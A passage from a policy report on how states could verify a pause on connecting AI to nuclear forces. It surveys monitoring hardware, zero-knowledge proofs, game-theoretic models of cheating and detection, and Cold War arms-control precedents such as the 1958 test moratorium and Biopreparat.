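| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they run | Early versions on sale, but probably hackable | Identify disguised programs, check chips against their designs, and get secure designs into leading chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Not ready; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Build the taps and jointly secured computers, and learn to confirm that only the declared work ran |
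| Analogue sensors | Meters compare power use and other signals with what declared work should produce | Not ready | Predict those signals, detect faked work, and build sensors and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Usable soon, but effectiveness unclear | No technical research listed |
| Interviews | Staff may reveal violations by accident | Usable soon, but effectiveness unclear | No technical research listed |
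| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Already in use, but effectiveness unclear | No technical research listed |

The paper lists the remaining work as unsolved problems, with no dates, and says most of them were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. It reports $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware-based methods. These sums are small for equipment that would have to withstand a determined government's attempts to defeat it.

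### Zero-knowledge proofs are getting much cheaper

A zero-knowledge proof about an AI model does not require a trusted chip, because the rival itself checks the mathematics. For years the main obstacle was the amount of computing required. The RAND paper cites a 2024 system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one inference, or run, of the 13-billion-parameter language model Llama-13B. From this, the paper estimates that the proof took 500,000 times as much computing as the inference.

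That estimate was probably far too high, because it assumed that each proof covered only one token (a word or piece of a word). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares a newer system with zkLLM, and its ratios only make sense if the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens. On that assumption, the RAND paper's method gives an overhead of about 260 times.

Proving has become much faster since then. In November 2026, Sable proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, using one graphics processor. Per parameter and token, it is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about six cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that they would leak a secret model's parameters after about 20,000 proofs.

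Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, does keep the parameters secret. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip, it generates proofs for a 400.7-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks one token of the model's output.

Other systems gain speed by checking less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to the record of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388.3 seconds for a full proof on a comparable 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method then reveals the values along one path through the network, including some of the model's parameters, which would be a serious drawback for a secret warning system. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested proofs of sampled layers on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but ran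 the largest only once.

Proofs about training could let a host show that an updated classifier came from the declared one through permitted retraining. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to answer a 512-token challenge about models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

These results suggest that the computing needed for a proof is no longer the main obstacle for a small warning classifier. A host could commit to its classifier, run it on test recordings chosen by the rival, and prove that it raised fewer false alarms than an agreed limit, without revealing which recordings it misclassified.

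A proof covers only the run the host chose to prove. It can't show that officers used the same classifier the night before, or that no other program was running. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses network taps, repeated recomputation and physical monitoring for the broader task of checking what else ran. The design would replace the recomputation with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

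Keeping the model secret may not be enough either. Daley's argument about leakage implies that a rival can learn from the timing and pattern of the answers. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says this doesn't show that a whole monitoring system would be safe against a hostile state.

### Why counting chips misses most coupling

Large training runs are a good target for monitoring because they are hard to hide and their specialised chips come from only a few factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites.

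A state could connect AI to its nuclear forces and stay well below these limits. Three H100s have enough memory to run a 100-billion-parameter model, and together they use about as much electricity as a kettle. Under the 16-chip limit, a command post could run five copies without being monitored. A narrow missile-warning classifier would need even less hardware. If training it took 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the lower threshold, one H100 could finish within a day.

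Even software for finding mobile missile launchers might not need a large data centre. Searching satellite images of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of China, at one pixel per square metre would mean processing 10 trillion pixels. If the software performs 250,000 operations on each pixel, one chip running 400 trillion operations a second could finish in under two hours. Collecting the images would be much harder than processing them.

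Three chips hidden in an existing server room would be very difficult to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis, which found that a hidden site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents could be detected but didn't establish the smallest site that could be found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deliberately leaves out small-scale computing, partly because 100 gaming graphics cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s. Checking at that level would mean monitoring consumer electronics.

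Compute monitoring could still help in two ways. A cap on large training runs would make the end of a pause less abrupt, because AI outside the nuclear forces would have improved less in the meantime. A large, unexplained military data centre would also give a rival a reason to ask questions.

The third benefit would come from the monitoring technology. According to the RAND paper, chip security features and network taps might also verify rules on small deployments of advanced models, because they observe the computing directly. Power meters would probably miss such deployments, and whistleblowers might not help because so few people would be involved. A host could therefore install security chips and taps in its declared command posts even if nobody was counting chips elsewhere. However, much of the equipment in those posts is not AI hardware, and an ordinary processor can run a small classifier.

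## Whether cheating would be caught in time to make restraint pay

Inspectors using the methods described so far would find some violations late and miss others. A pause could still hold if a would-be cheater expected to lose more after discovery than it gained beforehand. Much depends on the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by the other side.

### When cheating stops paying

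Suppose two rivals decide each year whether to keep to a pause. If both do, each gets a payoff of R that year. A state that cheats unnoticed gets T, and if both race openly, each gets P. T is larger than R, which is larger than P, so cheating is tempting even though both sides prefer the pause to a race. A discount factor, d, makes each year's payoff count for slightly less than the previous year's.

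Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T for L years, until its rival finds out, and P in every year after that:

[T(1 − d^L) + P d^L]/(1 − d)

Restraint is worth at least as much when R ≥ T − d^L(T − P), which rearranges to:

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the pause holds if the lag is at most six years. If the temptation rises to T = 9, the right-hand side rises to 0.75 and the longest tolerable lag falls to two years. These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real pause.

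Discovery usually depends on chance, so it is more realistic to give the rival a probability p of finding the violation each year. Cheating for one more year gains T − R. With probability p it also brings on the race, which costs R − P in every later year, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)/[d(R − P)]

With the same numbers, the minimum annual chance of detection is about 11% for the small temptation and 33% for the large one. A rival with an 11% chance each year would take nine years on average to find the violation, longer than the six-year limit for a fixed lag. Uncertainty about when detection will happen helps deterrence because the cheater might lose everything in the first year, and early losses count for more.

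Both conditions assume that the two sides expect to deal with each other indefinitely. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of a state that leaves its rival's spy satellites alone because it wants its own to survive. But he adds that this expectation also makes states bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms. Patient governments might therefore keep to a pause reliably but take years to agree on one.

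A pause with a fixed end is harder to sustain. If both sides expect to race when a five-year pause expires, the longest tolerable lag at the start falls from six years to two, even with the small temptation. When two years remain, a one-year lag is too long, because the cheater has little of the other side's restraint left to lose. Each side also expects the other to be tempted near the end, which gives it a reason to cheat earlier. Governments could reduce this problem by making renewal likely.

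### What a round of inspections achieves

Suppose a country declares 40 command sites, two of them contain forbidden connections, and inspectors visit ten at random each year. The chance that they miss both in a given year is 30/40 × 29/39, or 56%, so they have a 44% chance of visiting at least one. If inspectors recognise only half the violations they see, their chance of detecting one falls to 24%.

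That chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the temptation is small, which requires 11%, but not when it is large, which requires 33%. Inspectors would have to visit 15 sites to reach 34%. The host could also put its forbidden connection at a single site, which would cut the chance of detection with ten visits to 12.5%. Negotiating the number of visits, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963, therefore partly means negotiating the chance of detection.

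The calculation favors the inspectors by assuming that the violation is at a declared site and is still there when they arrive. Its 50% recognition rate may also be too high for software. But intelligence agencies add to the chance of discovery, and the cheater cannot know by how much. Allan Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts that uncertainty as an extra deterrent.

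### When an alarm is probably false

Inspectors can also accuse an honest state. An approved software update might look like a forbidden one, or a temporary maintenance cable like a hidden link. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and the checks raise an alarm in 80% of the years when it cheats and 10% of the years when it doesn't. In 1,000 such years, the rival would cheat in 50, producing 40 true alarms, and comply in 950, producing 95 false ones. About 30% of the alarms, 40 out of 135, would be true.

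The answer depends on the 5% starting estimate, which is a political belief. An official who thinks the chance of cheating is 30% would judge the same alarm 77% likely to be true, while one who starts at 1% would judge it 7% likely. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that both are reasoning correctly. He also objects to rating a verification system by its detection rate alone, because a government could detect every violation by always accusing the other side.

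O'Neill's main result is that a better verification system can leave its users less certain that an alarm is true. Suppose improved checks catch 90% of violations with only 5% false alarms, and this deters the rival enough to cut the chance of cheating from 5% to 1%. Because cheating would be rarer, an alarm would have only a 15% chance of being true, half the earlier figure. A government that insists on unambiguous evidence could therefore reject the system that protects it better.

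If every alarm ended the pause, two honest states would have a 65% chance of losing it to a false alarm within five years, assuming one check a year on each side and a 10% false-alarm rate. If a second, independent check with the same error rates confirmed an alarm, the chance that the alarm was true would rise from 30% to 77%. Krass recommends a standing commission of experts to deal with ambiguities before anyone alleges a violation.

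The State Department (2020) warned in its annual compliance report that it may take significant time to establish whether suspicious activity is a violation, a different reading of the rules or something permitted. A government cannot respond until it has reached a judgment, so this delay adds to the cheater's gain just as slower detection would.

### Where the simple model fails

**A third power.** If the United States and Russia pause while China does not, each gains less from restraint. Lowering R from 3 to 2 cuts the longest tolerable lag from six years to two, even with the small temptation. Finke treats an outsider catching up as the typical reason a state would withdraw from limits on AI. Including China would remove that problem but create another. If the United States resumed the race to punish Russia, it would also end its restraint towards China, which might have done nothing wrong.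 A third party would also mean more false alarms. With the same error rate, checks on three honest states would have a 79% chance of producing at least one in five years.

**Unequal and changing leads.** The payoffs above are the same for both sides and never change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.74 months. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the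 leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

The mechanism probably also applies to connecting AI to nuclear forces, though the dates do not, because they come from an illustrative scenario about developing AI. AI outside the nuclear forces would keep improving during a pause, so a hidden connection would be worth more each year. If this raised T from 5 to 9, the longest tolerable lag would fall from six years to two, and checks that were good enough at first would no longer be. Gan also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. For nuclear command, the bigger drawback would probably be the secrets that inspectors learn, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

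The model applies only if a cheater can be forced back into an ordinary race. If secret work could let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces, discovering it afterwards would change nothing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging AI agreements by how much defecting first improves a party's chance of winning the race, and prefers designs that make it hard to build a large lead. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it reports a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model.

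**A preference for restraint.** T may not be larger than R. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that it is, by measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under that measure, any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. On this view, each state prefers restraint if the others also hold back, and races only because it fears they will not.

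In an example with invented payoffs, mutual restraint gives each side 4, racing alone gives 3, an open race gives 2, and showing restraint while the other side races gives 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If an open race is more dangerous and worth only 1, a likelihood of one-half is enough. This is why *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that imperfect verification could support an agreement when the race is very dangerous. The checks would mainly give the parties some initial trust, which would grow as they saw each other comply.

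The game that best describes a pause on connecting AI to strategic forces depends on what the pause covers. Governments that say they do not want AI to launch weapons may already be in a stag hunt over launch decisions. A state might want a good missile-warning classifier whatever its rival does, because the classifier reduces the state's own false alarms. Tracking software looks most like the prisoner's dilemma, since a state that could find its rival's mobile missiles would benefit even more if the rival could not do the same.

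### What "adequate" has meant

American officials have usually defined good verification by whether it catches cheating in time. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, gave the best-known version of this standard. He said the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in Ford, *FMCT Verification*, 2009). The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the American standard in nearly the same terms.

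In a December 1987 address, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles from inspectors. But he said it could not test them, train crews to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, so they would not amount to a significant capability. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he told senators that a secret force would become less reliable over time without flight tests.

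This argument is weaker for software. A hidden program does not decay in storage, and engineers can test it indoors on recorded data. But officers still need practice with it before they can rely on it, and that practice may be harder to hide because many people take part in exercises.

People can disagree about what counts as "militarily significant." Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, traces the idea of "adequate" verification to American strategists of the 1960s, who wanted to detect significant violations before they damaged national security. The Reagan administration described its standard of "effective" verification in similar words but applied it much more strictly, arguing that even low-level cheating could give Moscow an advantage. The two groups disagreed about Soviet intentions and about whether a small lead in nuclear weapons mattered. Gallagher concludes that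 how much verification is enough depends on these political beliefs, which better instruments cannot settle.

The history of the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s, supports her. Krass notes that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance, while the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence. But even if the standard is political, some standards are more sensible than others. After reviewing almost 40 years of arms control, Krass concluded that only Nitze's kind of test was workable, because treating every violation as equally important creates disputes that no agreement can survive.

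The parties to a pause on coupling would have to agree in advance on which violations are significant. A hidden warning classifier might not be, but hidden software for finding submarines would. Ford observes that in a world without nuclear weapons, cheating would become significant almost immediately, with the first hidden weapon. Tracking software poses a similar problem because a single hidden copy could be a significant violation.

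James Baker, the secretary of state who followed up Nitze's work in later missile talks, added that verification should detect "patterns of marginal violations". Detecting such patterns would be useful for software, because retraining a classifier, sending its output to one more office and removing one approval step might each look harmless but could together create a system the pause forbids.

### What follows detection

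Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, argued in 1961 that a state has little to fear from inspectors if it expects to escape punishment even if its violation is detected. His 1960 study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered four consequences of a violation: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures to restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

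*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) recounts that Iklé expected little from world opinion because he thought people forget too quickly. Finke is more hopeful and treats reputation as the main reason for great powers to comply with limits on AI, at least if they cannot switch off one another's computers. Iklé's view seems safer for nuclear command, because a government that fears for its ability to retaliate is unlikely to give up a useful system to avoid bad publicity.

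He also doubted that restoring the military balance would deter much, because a cheater might gain if undetected and would be no worse off than before the agreement if caught. He summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The objection is weaker in the model, where a caught cheater also loses the benefits of mutual restraint, but that loss is small if the pause is worth little more than the race. A harsher response would deter better. If the cheater's payoff after discovery is −3 instead of 1, the longest tolerable lag for the large temptation rises from two years back to six.

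Punishment also hurts the country imposing it. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", since the injured country must spend more on defence and risk more intense military competition. Critics of the 1987 missile treaty used his argument. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* objected that Washington had failed to respond effectively to earlier Soviet violations and that the new treaty contained no penalties. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, also judge enforcement harder than verification, though their subject is a world without nuclear weapons.

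Other countries may not help respond to cheating. Roberts found that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's, because neither group felt directly threatened. Evidence can also fail to persuade allies. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its partners of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the accusations led many allies to doubt American evidence. Evidence from inside a rival's nuclear command would be even harder to present, because publishing it could expose the spy or the intercepted line that supplied it.

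Governments have many options between doing nothing and ending the agreement. NIPP (2018), a study of arms control violations, lists several, including renegotiation, diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions, breaking another limit in retaliation and improving one's own forces. Daley suggests planning graduated steps for AI agreements, such as adding inspections or suspending market access.

Retaliating in kind would often be a poor response to a violation of a pause on coupling. If Russia connected an untested AI model to its warning network, doing the same would not make the United States safer. It would do better to leave its own network unchanged and rely less on fast decisions. If the violation involved tracking software, the injured state could move its mobile launchers more often, use more decoys or send more submarines to sea. These steps would remove the benefit of cheating, as Nitze's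 test requires, without adding a second risky AI system. They cost money, and a state would have to prepare some of them before the pause began.

### How fast a state could break out

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. A pause is safest when breakout takes longer than others need to discover it, judge it and respond. Two estimates of how long breakout would take for AI in strategic forces differ greatly.

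The short estimate is that a state could break the pause within hours. Copying a 200-gigabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection takes less than three minutes. If the computers and data links are already in place, engineers could install the model, connect it to a data feed and send its output to a command post the same day. This estimate covers only what is technically possible, and no public record shows how quickly a nuclear command could do it.

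The long estimate is years, because of the slow changes to training and doctrine that Perry World House describes.

The estimates differ because one measures how long it takes to connect a system and the other how long it takes to rely on it. Suppose a rival needs 12 months to discover a violation, three to judge the evidence and six to respond, for a total of 21 months. The rival would have 15 months to spare if the cheater needed three years to use the system reliably, but would respond far too late if the cheater could benefit within a day.

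For most uses, the long estimate is the better guide in peacetime. A general who connected an unfamiliar model to missile warning would gain little and might cause a false alarm in his own headquarters. A secret system for automatic launch would also have little deterrent value, because the enemy would not know about it. Annual inspections with a modest chance of catching cheating might therefore be enough for a pause on AI in launch and warning, provided both sides thought the pause worthwhile.

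A pause limited to nuclear command would allow conventional forces to do the slow work legally. If they have already done it, the long estimate no longer holds, because the remaining step might take hours.

A crisis would also make cheating more tempting. Leaders who expect war within weeks care less about the later benefits of restraint, which in the model means a lower discount factor, d. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.5, deterring cheating requires certain detection within one period, even when the temptation is small. Inspectors could not achieve that, and governments might refuse to admit them during a crisis.

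Negotiators could try to lengthen the breakout time by limiting preparation as well as connection. Krass similarly argues that a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles in the 1960s would have been simple to check, whereas their deployment was very hard to monitor. A coupling pause could forbid joint exercises in which nuclear staff practise with AI tools, because exercises involve many witnesses and leave schedules and training records. That would slow a breakout in warning or strike planning, but it would do much less to slow one in tracking software unless the parties also restricted exercises by the conventional forces that use it every day.

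## Pauses and pledges that had no verification

The payoffs in those models are invented, but governments have made real promises of restraint that their rivals had little or no ability to verify. Four of these promises covered nuclear tests, short-range nuclear weapons, missile targeting and biological weapons, and their outcomes differed greatly from one another.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

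By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested hydrogen bombs, and fallout from open-air tests was alarming people around the world. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and agreed on the outline of a monitoring system. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year once talks on a permanent ban began, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. He added, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, that a suspension was not disarmament in itself and would matter only if it led to larger agreements.

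The United States began the pause on 31 October by breaking off an unfinished test series, and Britain stopped too, but the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this freed the United States from its offer, but said it would hold off for the time being. The Soviet tests had already ended on 3 November, and all three countries then refrained from testing for almost three years. Eisenhower could overlook the late tests partly because American sensors would detect any further ones.

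Those sensors worked well for explosions in the air, which scatter radioactive debris over long distances. Underground tests were much harder to detect. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter told colleagues that the Geneva experts had based their estimate of how well their system could detect such tests largely on a single explosion. Further American tests in October 1958 led US scientists to think the system would miss more underground tests than the experts had expected.

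No evidence has emerged that either side secretly set off a full nuclear explosion during the pause. But from January 1960, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory secretly ran about three dozen experiments in which nuclear reactions released less energy than a pound of TNT would. The US government did not count these as nuclear tests, so even a promise about explosions left room for dispute over what it covered.

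The Pentagon was also preparing to resume testing. Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, told the president in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* that he had ordered preparations for a small series of tests no earlier than February 1960 and a larger one by the middle of that year. In the autumn of 1959, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York argued on television that the country must not fall behind. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* noted that this brought the question into party politics.

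On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the testing moratorium would lapse two days later. The United States would then be "free to resume" testing, but it would give notice first, and its laboratories would keep working on weapons. The Soviet government had said in August that it would not test unless the West did. From then on, the pause depended on an American promise to give notice and a Soviet promise not to test first, and it lasted another 20 months.

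France had not promised to stop testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and had tested four by the end of April 1961. Soviet officials complained that the Western alliance would benefit from the results. The crisis over Berlin intensified in the summer of 1961. At the end of August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

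President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared for many months to resume testing while diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, recalled in his memoirs that Nikita Khrushchev told the weapons scientists of the decision on 10 July 1961, less than two months before the first test. The accounts could both be true, because laboratories on both sides had kept designing bombs during the pause, so the Soviet Union probably had many designs ready when Khrushchev gave the order. The two accounts do not establish when work on the test site began.

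None of this preparation broke the moratorium, which covered only explosions. A pause on coupling would have the same weakness if it did not restrict laboratory work or exercises. Its end would also be harder to detect. Washington learned that tests were resuming before the first explosion, but no outsider would notice when a rival connected a model to its warning network. One side might therefore keep to the pause for years after the other had ended it.

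### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992

Short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons include artillery shells, mines and the warheads of battlefield missiles. After a failed coup in August 1991, the Soviet Union was falling apart, and thousands of these weapons were scattered across republics about to become independent. These weapons were also the least protected part of the arsenal. Blair (1997) told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* that those built before the early 1980s had no electronic locks.

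On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He said he would do this however Moscow reacted, and invited Mikhail Gorbachev to do the same. Eight days later, Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear mines, nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to move naval and air-defence warheads into central storage. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin took over these promises for Russia and added others, including pledges to eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons and half of its air-launched ones.

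Both governments then acted quickly, with no inspectors watching. Russia had brought the tactical weapons home from the other former Soviet republics by May 1992, and Bush reported in July that the American withdrawal was complete. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia had cut its tactical arsenal by 75% and moved the rest into central storage.

American officials have had to rely mainly on their own intelligence. They accept that Russia gathered its warheads into fewer sites and probably made the reductions it announced. But they judge that Russia still has nuclear warheads for short-range army missiles such as the Iskander, a type of warhead that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had said they would eliminate. A Russian general told them in 2005 that he could not say his country would carry out all of its pledges. The foreign ministry's statement does not answer the charge, because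 warheads in central storage have not been eliminated.

The dispute is hard to resolve because the commitments were made only in speeches. Nobody precisely defined the weapon types or what counted as eliminating one, or declared how many there were at the start. Blair's 1997 testimony put the Russian tactical arsenal at 22,000. If that was the starting number, a 75% cut would have left 5,500, about three times the roughly 1,794 that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates today. Without a declared baseline, outsiders can't tell whether Russia has dismantled more since or one of the figures is wrong.

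The missing information still causes problems. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Acton and colleagues note that nobody outside Russia knows whether there are nuclear warheads in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. If there are none, the tension over them is needless, and in a conventional war NATO might bomb empty storage sites while trying to prevent a nuclear strike.

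A president could start a pause on connecting AI to strategic forces as Bush did, by announcing a halt and inviting others to match it. Bush's approach worked because he wanted the weapons withdrawn anyway, and most governments probably don't want AI that could launch missiles by itself, whatever others do. But moving thousands of warheads took trains, ships and guards, and moving them back would take the same, while software could be turned back on without any of that. Equipment that serves two purposes is also a problem. The Iskander launcher can fire both nuclear and conventional missiles, much as one classifier can serve both nuclear and conventional warning.

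### The 1994 agreement not to aim missiles

The nearest precedent for a promise about AI is a 1994 agreement about what American and Russian missile computers stored in memory. The Cold War had ended, but both countries still kept large numbers of missiles ready to fire within minutes. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin ordered their forces to stop aiming strategic missiles at targets by 30 May. The Public Papers of the Presidents' *Moscow Declaration* (1994) states this promise in one sentence, without defining a target or providing a way to check compliance. The two presidents mentioned only that there had been "important steps" when they issued the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security* (1994) that September.

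The two militaries carried out the order differently. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four types of American strategic missile held no target data. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that always needed an aim point, so crews set it to a spot in the open ocean. Blair found that Russian crews had switched their missiles to a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in memory.

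According to Blair, the Russian General Staff could re-aim all its silo-based missiles in ten seconds with one order over a computer network, and the Americans could do it just as quickly. He put the whole Russian procedure for launching on warning at 15 minutes, so re-aiming would take up about 1% of that time.

No outsider could check the promise. An inspector would have had to read the guidance computer, which stored some of the most secret information either country had, and the finding would have been valid for only ten seconds. In the U.S. House debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), the Republican Curt Weldon said the Pentagon had told Congress in writing that nobody could verify the promise. He proposed an amendment requiring the president to certify whether verification was possible. Ronald Dellums, who spoke against the amendment, agreed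 with Weldon about the missiles and objected only that Congress should not demand that a president certify things no president could know.

Supporters of the agreement argued that it was a sign of better relations and that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997). The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* also says it made an accidental nuclear war less likely. Blair accepted that safety benefit only for American missiles. He said an American missile launched by mistake would come down in the ocean, but a Russian one would automatically return to its main wartime target. Anyone who deliberately launched an American missile without permission could easily re-aim it first. Blair's description of the Russian system is very specific for something he said nobody could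 know for sure. If he was right, the agreement protected Russia from American accidents but did almost nothing for Americans.

It may also have misled people. Weldon counted 130 times Clinton had told audiences that Russian missiles no longer threatened them, often adding that none were pointed at American children. Weldon favoured more military spending, so he had his own reasons to object, but Clinton was stating as fact something his own defence department said it could not verify.

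The promises about AI so far look much like the June 1998 agreement between the United States and China not to aim missiles at each other. About a week after that agreement, a Pentagon briefing included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News* acknowledged that there were no details. Presidents Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons is just as short. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. That promise also included no way for a rival to check it.

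An unverified pledge can still help prevent accidents if the equipment fails safely. The American ocean setting did this because a missile would stay aimed at the ocean unless somebody intervened. Similarly, a state could build its network so that any link between an AI system and the launch terminals stays off unless several people switch it on. That would protect the state from its own mistakes whether or not a rival believed the pledge, but it would not protect against a rival that intends to switch on its own link in a crisis.

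Detargeting should in one respect have been easier to check than a pause on connecting AI to strategic forces, because it concerned a known number of missiles and one setting on each.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and Biopreparat

The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal and saw little military use for them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union among its members. Members promised never to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that had no peaceful justification, and to destroy any such agents they already had. The treaty created no inspectorate, but a state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

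Under this wording, legality depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the equipment can be the same. Satellites could photograph the buildings but couldn't show what the work was for. The Soviet Union used this ambiguity to hide one of the largest weapons programmes of the Cold War. Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that claimed to make medicines, ran much of it. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

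Evidence of the programme emerged slowly. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected a violation but had no proof. It first formally found the Soviet Union in violation in a compliance report in January 1984, nine years after the treaty took effect. Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Yeltsin confirmed the programme's existence in April 1992. By then it had run for 17 years under the ban, much longer than the six-year detection lag that was tolerable in the earlier example, even with a small temptation to cheat.

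Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had been convinced the Americans were running a secret programme too. He may have been excusing himself. But if the belief was common, the lack of inspections did harm by giving the United States no good way to show that it had stopped, as well as by letting the Soviet Union hide its own programme.

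Some of the questions remain open half a century later. In *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the U.S. Department of State judges that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and still has an offensive one. Russia denies this. The report also says the United States lacks the information to decide whether China ever eliminated a programme that American officials believe ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s.

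Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged voluntary declarations since 1987. A little over 110 of the 186 members sent one in 2024. Russia has regularly answered that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research, and has never listed its military sites. China has reported every year since 1989 without naming the two plants where the United States thinks it made biological weapons. Declarations on AI in nuclear command could easily be just as incomplete if nobody had the right to check them.

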